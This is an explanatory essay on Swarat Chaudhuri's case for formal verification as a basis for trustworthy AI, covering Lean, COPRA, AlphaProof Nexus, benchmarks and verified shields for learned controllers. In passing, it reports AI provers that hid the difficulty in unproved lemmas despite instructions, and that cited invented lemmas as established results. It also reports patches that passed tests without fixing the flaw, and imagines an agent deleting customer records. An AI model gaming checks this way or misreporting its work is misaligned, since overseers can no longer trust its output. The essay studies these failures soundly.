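# Swarat Chaudhuri's case for formal methods as a route to trustworthy AI

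## Chaudhuri's argument and the ideas it rests on

Swarat Chaudhuri is a computer scientist who trains machines to write programs and proofs and wants other machines to check them. He is a professor at the University of Texas at Austin and, according to the university, a Senior Staff Research Scientist at Google DeepMind. His background is in formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for stating what a system must do and proving that it does so. He argues that these techniques can give people grounds to trust AI, because a machine can check code and proofs in a way that it cannot check an essay or advice.

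Chaudhuri's 2007 doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania was on formal verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification in every case the specification covers. He took up machine learning around 2013. His lab at Austin, Trishul, now combines the two fields and aims to build systems that are reliable "by construction", meaning that their reliability comes from how they are built rather than from testing afterwards.

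On his homepage Chaudhuri names two "insights" behind his work. One is that people can train computers to write code and solve mathematical problems. The other is that these skills, once joined to perception and an understanding of ordinary language, can lead to AI that is "trustworthy, reliable, secure and highly capable". Hardly anyone in late 2026 would dispute the first. The second packs a great deal into one sentence, and Chaudhuri fills in the steps piecemeal, in interviews and essays. Put in order, they come to something like this:

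1. A model that learns only from examples keeps making small mistakes, and more computing power does not remove them all. In software, one small mistake can hand an attacker the whole system.
2. AI can learn to write both programs and formal proofs.
3. A machine can check a formal proof, so people can rely on the result without trusting, or even understanding, the model that produced it.
4. AI can make such proofs cheap enough for ordinary software.
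5. Much of what people want from AI outside software can also take the form of code or mathematics, with neural networks handling images, sounds and language.
6. People can write down, precisely enough for a machine, what they want the system to do.

The first premise comes from The Recursive's *The Big Open Question for AI*, an early 2023 interview in which Chaudhuri said that language models lack a "sense of truth", that more computing might help a little, and that a real solution would take decades. He was talking about the ChatGPT of that time, and models have improved so much since then that his forecast now looks too pessimistic. His narrower point is more convincing: even a model with a low error rate makes some errors, and an attacker needs only one hole. As a remedy, he described giving the model proofs along with program text, such as a proof that every variable has a meaningful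 value before anything uses it.

He is most expansive about the fifth premise. In a 2024 interview on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk he imagined code execution and formal proofs informing all sorts of decisions, while neural networks translate between that reasoning and the mess of human language and raw signals. (His own research on such hybrids goes by the name of neurosymbolic programming.)

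Chaudhuri mostly takes the sixth idea for granted. It comes up in a thought experiment from the same interview. Suppose some people write down the properties that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, must have. An AI then produces a huge amount of low-level code that no human can read, plus a formal proof that the code has those properties. Chaudhuri gave two practical reasons why someone might object. No AI of 2024 could do it, and requirements change over time, so people may want a way into the code to maintain it. Neither reason concerns the possibility that people wrote down the wrong properties.

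### Specifications, proofs and checkers

A specification is a precise statement, in logic or code, of the property a system must have. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, a first attempt might require each number in the output to be at least as large as the one before it. But a program that always returns an empty list also meets that specification. Adding the requirement that the output contain exactly the numbers in the input, each appearing the same number of times, completes the specification.

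A programmer would usually test such a program by running it on some lists and checking the results. Testing can expose a fault, but it can't cover every list because there are infinitely many. A proof shows, from the program's text, that the program meets its specification for every list.

Proofs can contain mistakes, but a program called a proof checker can catch them if the proof is formal, meaning that every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The checker confirms that each step obeys the rules. This is routine, even though finding a proof may take great ingenuity or a very large computer, and a checker can be small enough for experts to inspect closely. Proof assistants such as Lean, Coq and Isabelle are larger pieces of software built around such a checker, in which people or AI write the proofs.

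The third premise depends on this difference in difficulty between finding a proof and checking one. If the checker is sound, it does not matter whether the proof came from a professor or from a language model that guessed ten thousand times. People still have to trust the checker, the specification, and the match between the formal description of the program and the program that runs.

### A loop that has to stop

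Chaudhuri gave a small example of a proof about a program in the 2024 interview. It concerns a loop, a piece of code that repeats as long as some condition holds:

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
```

The property to prove is that the loop eventually stops. If n = 5, the difference n − i is 5 before the first pass. Each pass raises i by one, so the difference falls by one until it reaches 0. The condition i < n then fails and the loop ends.

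Running the program would have shown that the loop stops for n = 5, but the argument works for any whole number n. The difference n − i is also a whole number, goes down by one at each pass, and cannot drop below zero while the loop is running. A whole number cannot keep falling forever without passing zero, so the loop stops. Chaudhuri calls this an inductive argument, and the prover's work is to find the right quantity to track.

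Checking the proof would reveal an error in the loop. Suppose a programmer adds a line that also raises n by one on each pass. Then n − i stays at 5 and the loop runs forever. The claim that n − i falls is now false, so a checker rejects the proof at that step.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Chaudhuri accepts the theorem but denies that it matters much in practice. He says that most loops people write stop for some simple reason like the one above, that software can search for that reason, and that even plain enumeration of candidate expressions works quite well. When the search fails, the tool reports a problem and the programmer rewrites the code. The tool therefore also rejects some programs that would have stopped, which he is happy to accept.

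He offered no figures for "most", though the reasoning seems right. Turing's theorem rules out a method that can tell whether any given program stops, but an engineer only needs one that works on the programs at hand. Richer properties are harder to prove. Showing that an operating system keeps one user's files from another, for example, takes a far longer specification and proof than showing that a program stops, and the obstacle there has been human labour much more than Turing's theorem.

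### One theorem in Lean

People who write proofs in Lean do it with tactics. A tactic is one proof step, which turns the current goal into simpler goals. Here is a complete proof that adding any natural number n to zero gives n:

```
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [← Nat.add_assoc, ih]
```

In Lean, 0 + n = n needs a proof even though it looks obvious. Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number, so n + 0 = n is the version that holds by definition.

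The first tactic, `induction`, replaces the one goal with two. The first new goal is the case of zero, 0 + 0 = 0. The second is to show that 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1 for any number k, assuming that 0 + k = k. The name `ih` stands for that assumption. The tactic `rfl` closes the first goal, since both sides compute to the same number. For the second goal, `rw` regroups 0 + (k + 1) as (0 + k) + 1, then uses the assumption to replace 0 + k with k. That leaves k + 1 = k + 1, which Lean closes automatically, completing the proof.

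Chaudhuri remarked in the interview that all of this is just Lean and has nothing to do with AI. AI can help by choosing the tactics. Given the current goal, a language model can suggest a tactic, and Lean either applies it and returns the new goals or reports an error, after which the model can try again. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot make Lean accept a false theorem, provided the checker is sound. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Chaudhuri cites as a good example, learns from this kind of feedback.

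The same machinery works for programs, because Lean is also a programming language and a claim about a program can be stated and proved as a theorem. In a workshop talk, *AI and the Verified Software Grand Challenge*, Chaudhuri (2025) discussed AI's potential to solve software verification as a whole. He also discussed CSLib, a shared Lean library for computer science modeled on Mathlib, the library mathematicians use. New proofs can reuse the basic definitions in such a library.

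### Cheaper proofs instead of compute thresholds

Chaudhuri has intervened directly in AI policy once, with an argument that relies on the fourth premise, that AI can make proofs easy to produce. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among many other things, required developers to report to the government on models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A month later, Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama (2023) attacked that requirement in *A security loophole in Biden's AI executive order*, a guest essay for Politico. Armando Solar-Lezama is a computer scientist at MIT who, like Chaudhuri, works on program synthesis, the automatic search for programs that meet a specification.

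They objected to the rule on three grounds. First, they argued that it was inadequate because smaller models can do serious harm. Their example was FraudGPT, a dark-web service that writes malicious code. A criminal can build something like it by training a general-purpose model further on malicious code, and the starting model can be well below the reporting threshold. Second, they thought the rule unnecessary because society can build targeted defences against particular misuses. Third, they feared that reporting duties might grow into the licensing that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for, and that ever more modest projects would fall under it as computing got cheaper. They warned, in a sentence MIT News highlighted, that such rules "could start hurting the outsiders", meaning academics, small companies and independent groups.

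Formal verification was their example of a targeted defence. Most cyberattacks exploit bugs, so software with fewer bugs gives attackers, human or AI, less to exploit. Verification used to take too much labour for wide use. They wrote that the models that worried the White House could reduce that labour by finding the proofs automatically. Kathleen Fisher of RAND and Byron Cook of Amazon Web Services, who both have long experience in the field, have since made a similar case in *The Great Security Update*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

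The first objection looks stronger now than it did in 2023. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. Biden's threshold would have missed them. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama had a different failure in mind, since they worried about small models in criminal hands and these are leading models from a leading company. The disclosure also counts against using compute as the trigger more than against having a trigger at all. Kaplan also discusses limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text, and finds drawbacks there too.

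The essay is most vulnerable to the second objection. It describes the order as dealing with models that could help make deadly weapons, carry out cyberattacks or escape human oversight. Verified software helps defend against cyberattacks but does nothing to stop a model from explaining how to culture a pathogen. It helps partly with oversight, because a model trying to break out of its container would find fewer software flaws to exploit. But the order referred to evading control "through means of deception or obfuscation", and a model can mislead its supervisors without exploiting any bug. Even ordinary fraud often works by tricking a person into making a payment, which the bank's software then processes as specified.

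A defender of the essay can answer that some of these dangers were guesswork. Paul Scharre called all three risks "somewhat speculative" in the copy of the order annotated by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. But that uncertainty is a reason to ask for evidence, and a reporting rule is one way to get it. A government can require reports and pay for verification at the same time. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama themselves credited the order with recognising that AI could help secure software.

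Their fear of creeping regulation was never properly tested, because the Trump administration rescinded the order. An April 2025 editor's note on Bowen's *Biden's Sweeping AI Executive Order Is Here* (2023) confirms this. On June 2, 2026, the same administration issued its own order, which IST's *Rapid Reaction* (2026) describes as an attempt to encourage American AI while strengthening cyber defences. The order's framework for AI companies is voluntary, but the speakers in AEI's *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?* discuss critics who share the earlier worry and expect the framework to become coercive.

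### Finding flaws and fixing them

The hope expressed in the essay that AI would strengthen software more than it helps attackers has had a large practical trial in 2026, though with bug-hunting rather than proofs. In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use its models to look for security flaws. By early November, the project had produced 37,966 findings, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, published in Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic's public ledger listed 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers and another 217 as fixed.

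Those figures come from Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that between September 8 and November 2 the number of findings grew by 11,813 and the number of fixes by 15. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article that checked the numbers against Anthropic's dashboard, found 629 patched flaws; the 217 counts only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. Repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products do not appear at all. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Still, the 629 patches cover about one in eight of the 5,087 reported flaws.

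Human review is the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the October count at more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which staff had reviewed about 6,000. Maintainers then have to judge the reports they receive. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, reviewed 34 reports from Anthropic and, according to Poireault, found that 19 described no vulnerability. Maintainers also have less time for this work, because Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the wait before the company publishes a serious flaw from 90 days to 30.

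All this supports Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama's claim that the world's software is full of bugs, and it suggests that finding them one at a time will not be enough. A proof rules out a whole class of bugs in advance, so nobody has to triage them. Glasswing provides no evidence on whether AI can supply such proofs for sprawling, half-documented programs like curl.

The repairs show more clearly where proofs would help, because mid-2026 models were poor at them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complex flaws under a range of conditions. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and introduced no wrong behaviour, and few patches met that standard. Some closed only part of the hole, some passed the tests without fixing the root cause,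 and some quietly changed what the application did. Requiring a proof could rule out faulty patches that pass a test suite, but somebody would first have to write down which behaviour is right, and software often has no such specification.

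## Machine-checked proofs as grounds for trust

Chaudhuri's most detailed argument for relying on checked proofs is in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024), a position paper he wrote with six other researchers. In 2024, researchers usually improved a language model's mathematics by training it on mathematical web pages and then on worked solutions. Chaudhuri and his coauthors doubted that more of this training would enable models to do research mathematics.

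Data for research mathematics was scarce. The internet is full of worked school problems, but nobody can collect worked solutions to a question that is still open. Research results were also hard to check. A program can compare a numerical answer to a competition problem with the answer key, but a research result is usually a proof, and language models write false steps that look right. Even experts can disagree for years about a long proof, and models that checked their own work had given mixed results.

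A proof assistant rejects false steps, and every proof it accepts can become a new training example. Developers can therefore let a model attempt many unsolved theorems, train it on the proofs that pass, and repeat. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof did this with about a hundred million formal statements, which AI had translated from about a million competition-style problems. The system tried both to prove and to disprove each statement, so even a mistranslated problem gave it something to learn from. People could not have written that much by hand; one collection of human-written proofs in six formal languages came to only 500 megabytes. Yang and colleagues admit that the gains from this loop tend to shrink after a few rounds.

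They proposed ladders of ability for several tasks, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Two of them matter here:

| Level | Proving theorems | Verified reasoning in natural language |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Checking a formal proof | Reasoning step by step with no check |
| 1 | Suggesting lemmas or steps to a person | Having a neural network check the steps |
| 2 | Automating one kind of goal with hand-written tactics | Using software for calculation and algebra |
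| 3 | Proving simple theorems in any field | Moving freely between ordinary language and a system like Lean |
| 4 | Running whole formalization projects alone | Finding and solving the mathematics in everyday tasks, such as planning a trip |
| 5 | Solving problems beyond the human level | – |

The right-hand column reflects their view that formal and informal methods complement each other. Few everyday questions can be translated fully into Lean, but a model might reason in English, translate the steps that can be formalized, and drop any that fail Lean's check. The result would not be a full proof, and someone would still have to judge whether the formal parts match the English around them. That judgement gets harder towards the top of the column, since planning a trip involves common sense and personal taste as well as constraints.

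### COPRA

Chaudhuri's lab had already built a prover that works by exchanging messages with a proof assistant. *An In-Context Learning Agent for Formal Theorem-Proving* (Thakur, Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2023) describes COPRA, a search program that uses GPT-4, a general-purpose model with no special training on formal proofs.

One of their examples is the theorem that if x is even, so is x times x. In Lean's notation the assumption, named `h`, is `x % 2 = 0`, where `%` gives the remainder after division. The goal is `x * x % 2 = 0`. The exchange went like this:

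1. GPT-4 suggested rewriting the goal with `h`. Lean returned an error, because `x % 2` does not appear in the goal.
2. COPRA recorded the failure and sent the error back. GPT-4 tried a lemma from Lean's library, which did not fit either.
3. GPT-4 then suggested a different lemma, and Lean accepted it. The goal became `x % 2 * (x % 2) % 2 = 0`.
4. GPT-4 suggested rewriting with `h` again. This time `x % 2` was there to replace, and two routine steps finished the proof.

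The tactic that failed at the start worked three suggestions later. COPRA could try it again because it keeps a separate list of failures for each state of the proof.

COPRA also keeps the chain of states that led to the current one. If a tactic is legal but leaves a goal at least as hard as one already in the chain, COPRA rejects it, which stops the proof from going in circles. If a set number of suggestions at one state don't complete the proof, COPRA returns to the previous state to try another branch.

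Thakur and colleagues tested it on miniF2F, a set of 244 formal problems at roughly the level of school competitions. All the rows here use GPT-4:

| Method | Problems proved |
|---|---|
| Whole proof, one attempt | 33 (13.5%) |
| Whole proof, as many attempts as COPRA used queries | 39 (16.0%) |
| COPRA without backtracking | 60 (24.6%) |
| COPRA | 65 (26.6%) |
| COPRA with retrieved lemmas | 71 (29.1%) |
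| COPRA with retrieved lemmas and informal proofs | 73 (29.9%) |

COPRA could make at most 60 queries per problem; raising the limit to 100 brought the last figure to 75. Most of the improvement came from working one step at a time with Lean's feedback, while backtracking added only five solved problems. ReProver, a system trained on Lean proofs, solved 61.

These scores are now out of date. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), two newer agents each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a notoriously hard undergraduate mathematics contest. But the approach of combining a general model with feedback from the checker has held up well.

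### From competition problems to open ones

In December 2024, Yang and colleagues wrote that level 5 of theorem proving seemed "categorically out of reach" for existing systems. Seventeen months later, a Google DeepMind team that included Chaudhuri reported solutions to nine open Erdős problems, which are questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years.

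*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AlphaProof Nexus. A mathematician gives it a Lean file that states the theorem and has `sorry` in place of a proof. `sorry` is a Lean placeholder that closes any goal without proving it. Google's Gemini model then edits the permitted parts of the file, and Lean compiles the result and returns any errors. If `sorry` is still there when a session ends, the model adds notes on what it learned, and the next session starts from that file.

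Beyond that basic loop, the full version can send individual gaps to AlphaProof and keeps a shared pool of partial proofs. Cheaper models compare and rate these, because Lean can check only whether a proof is complete, not which of two incomplete proofs is better. A final check confirms that the proof compiles and that the theorem has not been improperly changed.

The full version solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it tried, at a few hundred dollars each, not counting the money spent on the 344 failures. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The team later tried the basic version on the nine solved Erdős problems, and it solved all of them too, though it cost two to five times as much on two of the hardest. AlphaProof by itself and the basic version with smaller models both solved none. General language models had improved so much that most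 of the full version's extra components no longer mattered.

A later prover, *h1* (2026), reproduced five of the six Erdős results its developers chose for comparison. On the sixth, every attempt ran into Lean's time limits. So checking can take substantial computing time too, at least for the inefficient proofs that a search produces along the way.

The 2024 remark about level 5 is out of date. That level includes solving open problems, which AI now does, though not reliably, at least on a modest budget. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom picked 68 problems still open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty, and gave five AIs $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled 3% of them in Lean, and the others settled none.

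Formalization projects, which make up level 4, have also moved quickly. Gauss, an agent from the company Math, Inc., wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify the prize-winning proofs on the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. For dimension 8 it started from a plan people had prepared, but for dimension 24 it worked from the original paper. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes another system, which turns a whole paper into a network of lemmas and proves them from the bottom up.

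The position paper by Yang and colleagues was less accurate in predicting that AI would make its discoveries inside formal systems, because checking them would otherwise take too much work. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that AIs reasoning in ordinary language have also solved research problems, including some of Erdős's, although experts then have to check the proofs. Some discoveries hardly need a proof assistant. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The counterexample is a set of formulas that anyone can test with ordinary algebra software. Trust depends on someone being able to check the result easily, and Lean is the most general way to make that possible.

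Relying on Lean proofs requires some trust in Lean itself. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents the collection of statements used in the Erdős runs, counts a proof as correct only if Lean's core checker accepts it without forbidden axioms. The paper notes that this assumes the checker is sound, and mentions an exploit that Lean's developers have since fixed. A bug in a small, public program is far less worrying than a language model's errors, but a prover that makes thousands of attempts is also quite likely to stumble on bugs.

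### Proofs about software

seL4 is the standard example of what verified software costs. It is a microkernel, the minimal core of an operating system. Proving it correct took its developers more than 20 person-years, and the specifications and proofs run to about 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. Gauss's sphere-packing proofs are about as long. The two are hard to compare, because lines of Isabelle and Lean differ and the sphere-packing work followed proofs that mathematicians had already published. Still, the sheer volume of formal text no longer looks like the obstacle it was.

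The position paper gives other reasons why software may be harder for AI. A theorem about a program involves data types and procedures invented for that program, whereas number theory deals with objects that mathematicians have studied for centuries. Real systems are also large and keep changing, and each change can break the proof.

In a 2025 talk, Chaudhuri called software verification a "longstanding grand challenge" and suggested that CSLib, the shared Lean library for computer science, could help AI tools with it. Evidence from mathematics supports him, since Tsoukalas and colleagues found that their successes clustered in fields where Lean's mathematical library is mature. A library of standard algorithms and data structures should help in the same way, though it can't contain the parts that are unique to a given program.

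Chaudhuri's lab also tried to measure how far AI had got. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, took 161 small programming tasks from a well-known test called HumanEval and wrote a Lean specification for each by hand. Writing one took 25 minutes on average, and reviewing it another 15. A model sees only the description in English and has to complete four steps:

1. Write a formal specification.
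2. Prove that it is equivalent to the hidden human one.
3. Write the program.
4. Prove that the program meets the human specification.

The first two steps certify the specification and the last two certify the code, with Lean checking both proofs. CLEVER's human-written specifications describe the right answer in a form that Lean cannot run, which avoids a problem found in earlier tests. If a specification of the Fibonacci numbers contains the rule for computing them, for example, a model can copy the rule into its program and the proof becomes trivial.

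The best result in the original paper was one task completed out of 161. Claude 3.7 with COPRA proved 14 programs correct, more than any other combination, but tasks with manageable specification proofs often had difficult program proofs, so few models completed both halves of the same task. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of the benchmark, reports much better scores, but only for the fourth step. Given programs that people had already checked, a specialised system called Goedel-Code-Prover proved 54.0% of them correct, while general reasoning models proved at most 23.6%. The auditors also had to fix problems in the benchmark itself.

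*VERINA* (2025), a rival benchmark, fairly criticizes CLEVER for needing a correct specification before it can judge the one a model writes, since a company that already had a correct specification wouldn't need a model to write it.

### The kernel nobody can read

CLEVER's tasks are single functions, whereas Chaudhuri's thought experiment imagines an entire verified Linux kernel. In the 2024 interview, he called AI that could write such an unreadable kernel and its proof "at this point fantasy", because no system could produce large amounts of highly reliable code with people only specifying what it should do.

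He therefore wanted, "at least in the short run", proofs that people can understand at module boundaries, the points where one part of a system hands work to another. Engineers would design the overall structure and the machine would fill in the details. Programmers already work this way when they ask the operating system to open a file without reading the machine code that opens it. He said that hardly anyone knows all of Linux in detail. He thought mathematicians could split up huge proofs the same way, with each person responsible for one piece and a checker making sure that the pieces fit.

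Verifying modules separately seems sensible in the long run too. If each module has its own specification, engineers can replace one module and re-prove only that module. With a single proof covering all the code, they might have to start over with every new requirement. Clear boundaries between modules also make it easier to know where to look when a proof fails.

AI can now translate large programs from one programming language into another, which was part of what Chaudhuri called fantasy. Unless a proof comes with the translation, only testing and use provide evidence that the new version behaves like the old one. If the new language is Rust, the compiler rules out some memory errors, except in passages that programmers mark as unsafe, but a program without those errors can still give wrong answers.

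Code translation ought to be a favourable case for proof. As Yang and colleagues pointed out, the old code is already a complete specification for the new code, so nobody has to write one. The obstacles are producing a proof of that size and giving an exact mathematical account of what programs in both languages do. Given what happened with Erdős problems between 2024 and 2026, it would be rash to say that this will take long. But AI is still much better at writing large programs than at proving anything about them.

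### Trusting the proof and trusting the model

The failed attempts of AlphaProof Nexus show how important the checker is. Tsoukalas and colleagues read the most promising ones and found that the agent had often moved the whole difficulty into a single unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. It did this even when told not to. They also found that some attempts relied on lemmas that the agent had made up but described as established results from the literature.

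None of that was accepted, because Lean does not count a proof as finished while any `sorry` remains. The nine Erdős proofs are sound even though the model behind them invents references, which illustrates Chaudhuri's claim that people can rely on a result without trusting its source.

Trust in a machine-checked proof does not extend to the model's other output. If the same model summarises a medical paper or recommends a supplier, no checker catches its mistakes before they reach the reader. A longer record of correct proofs would add little reason to trust that output, because the checker rejected the incorrect proofs before anyone saw them.

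A proved program is safe only in the respects its specification covers (whether people can write down what they really want is a separate difficulty). The sorting specification in the opening example constrains only the output list. It does not limit the program's running time or forbid it to send a copy of the list to a stranger. A model might leave such a gap by accident, and one that someone had tampered with could exploit it. A better specification can close any gap that people think of, and for a sorting function they can probably think of them all.

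An AI agent that acts in the world is a harder case, because no finished piece of code contains everything it will do. Suppose Chaudhuri's kernel existed, with a proof that it enforces every user's permissions. If a company gave an AI agent the administrator's password and the agent decided to delete the customer records, the kernel would follow its specification and delete them.

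## Writing learned systems as programs that can be checked

Chaudhuri has also worked on AI systems that act, such as controllers for robots and computer networks. On his homepage, he calls safety and robustness the central challenges in this work. He writes as much of the system as possible in code, because people can read code and software can analyse it before the system acts. Most of the methods date from 2018 to 2022, and he and his colleagues tested them on problems that look small today.

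Chaudhuri calls the approach neurosymbolic programming, but in the 2024 interview (transcribed by Geometor, 2024) he complained that people use the word "neurosymbolic" for so many things that it has "lost all meaning". His own definition is strict, requiring both a programming language in which a model can combine ordinary code with neural networks and methods for discovering programs in that language. For instance, a neural network might identify the objects in a scene while ordinary code determines how to respond to them. The code can also include existing knowledge, such as equations from physics.

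### Programs that imitate a neural driver

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The system learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that is usually a neural network. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) wanted a programmatic policy instead, a short program that people can read. They tested their framework, PIRL, in the car-racing simulator TORCS, where the policy reads 29 sensors and controls steering and acceleration.

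Searching for a program by reward alone works badly, because small changes to a program can change the reward erratically. PIRL uses a neural network as a guide:

1. Train a neural network to drive, and record what it does on a lap.
2. Search the short programs that fit a template written by a person, and pick the one whose actions are closest to the network's.
3. Let that program drive, and record what the network would have done in each situation the program got into.
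4. Add those records to the data and search again, until the program's reward stops improving.

The third step matters because an imperfect program gets into difficult situations that the network never encounters. Without this step, 12 hours of searching produced no program that could finish the race. The search also failed without the template.

Rewritten for readability, one of the resulting programs for acceleration is:

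```
if -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40
accelerate = 3.97 * (target - RPM)
           + 0.01 * (sum of the last five values of target - RPM)
           + 48.79 * (previous RPM - RPM)
```

`TrackPos` is the car's position relative to the middle of the track, and `RPM` is the engine speed. The program sets a slightly higher target engine speed when the car is almost exactly in the middle. The last three lines are a PID controller, a standard engineering device, which the template supplied. The search found the numbers and the condition.

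The program was slower than the network, taking 62 seconds per lap against 54 on the easier track and 159 against 110 on the harder one. But it finished on all four tracks that neither had seen in training, while the network crashed on all of them. Verma and colleagues also proved that when the engine speed barely changes over the last few readings, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. This guarantees a kind of smoothness but not that the car stays on the road, which would take a mathematical model of the car and the track to prove.

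The car might succeed on new tracks because its acceleration program uses only two of the 29 sensors, or because it drives more slowly. A network with the same few sensors and a reward for caution might do just as well. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, a 2025 paper that returns to the racing task, argues that the usual tests don't show how well programs can generalize.

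A program that imitates a network also tends to copy its failures. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, ran PIRL's method 25 times on each of five tracks, and it crashed exactly as often as the network it imitated. Their own method, PROPEL, starts from a simple program written by hand and adds a neural network's output to the program's:

h(s) = π(s) + λf(s)

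Here s is the current situation, π is the program, f is the network, and λ is a small number that limits the network's influence. PROPEL trains f while holding π fixed, so that the sum drives better than the program alone. It then searches for a new program that imitates the sum. Once it has one, it drops the network and repeats the process. Training works well on networks because small adjustments to a network change its behavior smoothly, and the search turns each improvement back into readable code.

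The table gives the median lap time and the share of runs that crashed. A dash means that more than half of them crashed.

| Track | Neural network | PIRL's method | PROPEL | Hand-written program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 79 s, 24% | 108 s, 24% | 94 s, 4% | 313 s, 0% |
| E-Road | 90 s, 28% | 127 s, 28% | 119 s, 4% | 323 s, 0% |
| Aalborg | 101 s, 40% | 163 s, 40% | 147 s, 12% | 244 s, 0% |
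| Ruudskogen | –, 68% | –, 68% | 125 s, 16% | 340 s, 0% |
| Alpine-2 | –, 92% | –, 92% | 257 s, 16% | 403 s, 0% |

PROPEL clearly beats PIRL's method, but the last column shows that the hand-written program, though slow, never crashed. When the researchers started PROPEL from a neural network, it failed on several tracks, so a good part of its reliability came from the person who wrote the first program. PROPEL also did less well on unfamiliar tracks than the 2018 results might suggest. Of the 20 pairings of a training track with a different test track, PROPEL's programs usually finished in 10 and the networks in 2.

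### A verified safeguard during learning

Occasional crashes during training are harmless in a simulator, but a real robot has to train safely. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduces REVEL, a method for safe training that avoids verifying the neural network. Verifying the network after every update is another approach, but the verifiers of 2020 could not verify even one of the paper's networks within half an hour.

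REVEL keeps a neural policy, a simple symbolic policy called the shield, and a set of situations that it has proved safe. This set includes every starting situation and no dangerous one, and the shield can never leave it as long as the environment stays within assumed limits. The proof is inductive, like the one for the loop in Chaudhuri's interview. Before each action, REVEL works out every situation the network's choice could lead to. If all of them are in the safe set, REVEL takes the network's action, and otherwise it takes the shield's.

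Training can therefore change the network freely without affecting the proof. From time to time, REVEL builds a better shield by imitating the improved policy, and proves the new shield safe. The updated shields restrict the network less than a fixed shield would. In a cruise-control test, REVEL closed the gap to the car in front faster than a system with a fixed shield, and still braked in time.

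Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with two standard learning algorithms, one of them designed for safe learning, on ten control problems. Each of the two broke the safety rules during training on eight of the problems. REVEL matched or beat the performance of the algorithm not designed for safe learning on seven. However, the proofs took a lot of computing time. On one simulated road, REVEL spent about seven hours on shields and 16 minutes training the network.

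The guarantee also depends on a worst-case model of how the surroundings behave, a first safe shield, and a definition of danger, all of which the researchers wrote by hand for each problem. If a real road is more slippery than the model allows, the proof no longer applies. The researchers warn that correct safety specifications are hard to write and that inexpert users may feel "an unwarranted sense of security".

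### Training against the worst case

REVEL corrects a network from outside. Yang and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution*, instead train the network to be safe within the code that surrounds it. One of their examples is this small neurosymbolic program:

```
# x can be anything from -5 to 5
y = network(x)
if y <= 1:
    z = x + 10
else:
    z = x - 5
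# requirement: z <= 1
```

The first branch always breaks the requirement, because z is then at least 5, while the second always meets it. The program is therefore safe only if the network's output is above 1 for every x. Ordinary training has trouble finding such a network because it reduces an error gradually through small adjustments. Here a small change in y usually leaves z unchanged, so the error doesn't show which adjustments would help.

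Differentiable symbolic execution, or DSE, treats the choice of branch as random. Suppose the network's output can lie anywhere from −2 to 2, and three quarters of that range leads to the first branch. DSE then gives that branch a probability of 3/4. It multiplies each branch's probability by how badly the branch can break the requirement, and adds these products to get a safety loss. Raising the network's outputs now lowers the loss gradually, so training can reduce it step by step.

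Larger programs have too many paths to examine, so DSE samples them and may miss a rare dangerous one. A low training loss therefore doesn't guarantee safety. After training, a separate, stricter analysis splits the starting conditions into thousands of small boxes and calculates what share of the resulting paths it can prove safe. On four simulated tasks, including a thermostat and aircraft collision avoidance, the share was about 80% with as few as 200 training examples. The leading earlier method, which Yang and Chaudhuri had extended for the comparison, failed on three of the four. But 80% does not prove the system safe, and three of the tasks used networks with fewer than 9,000 parameters.

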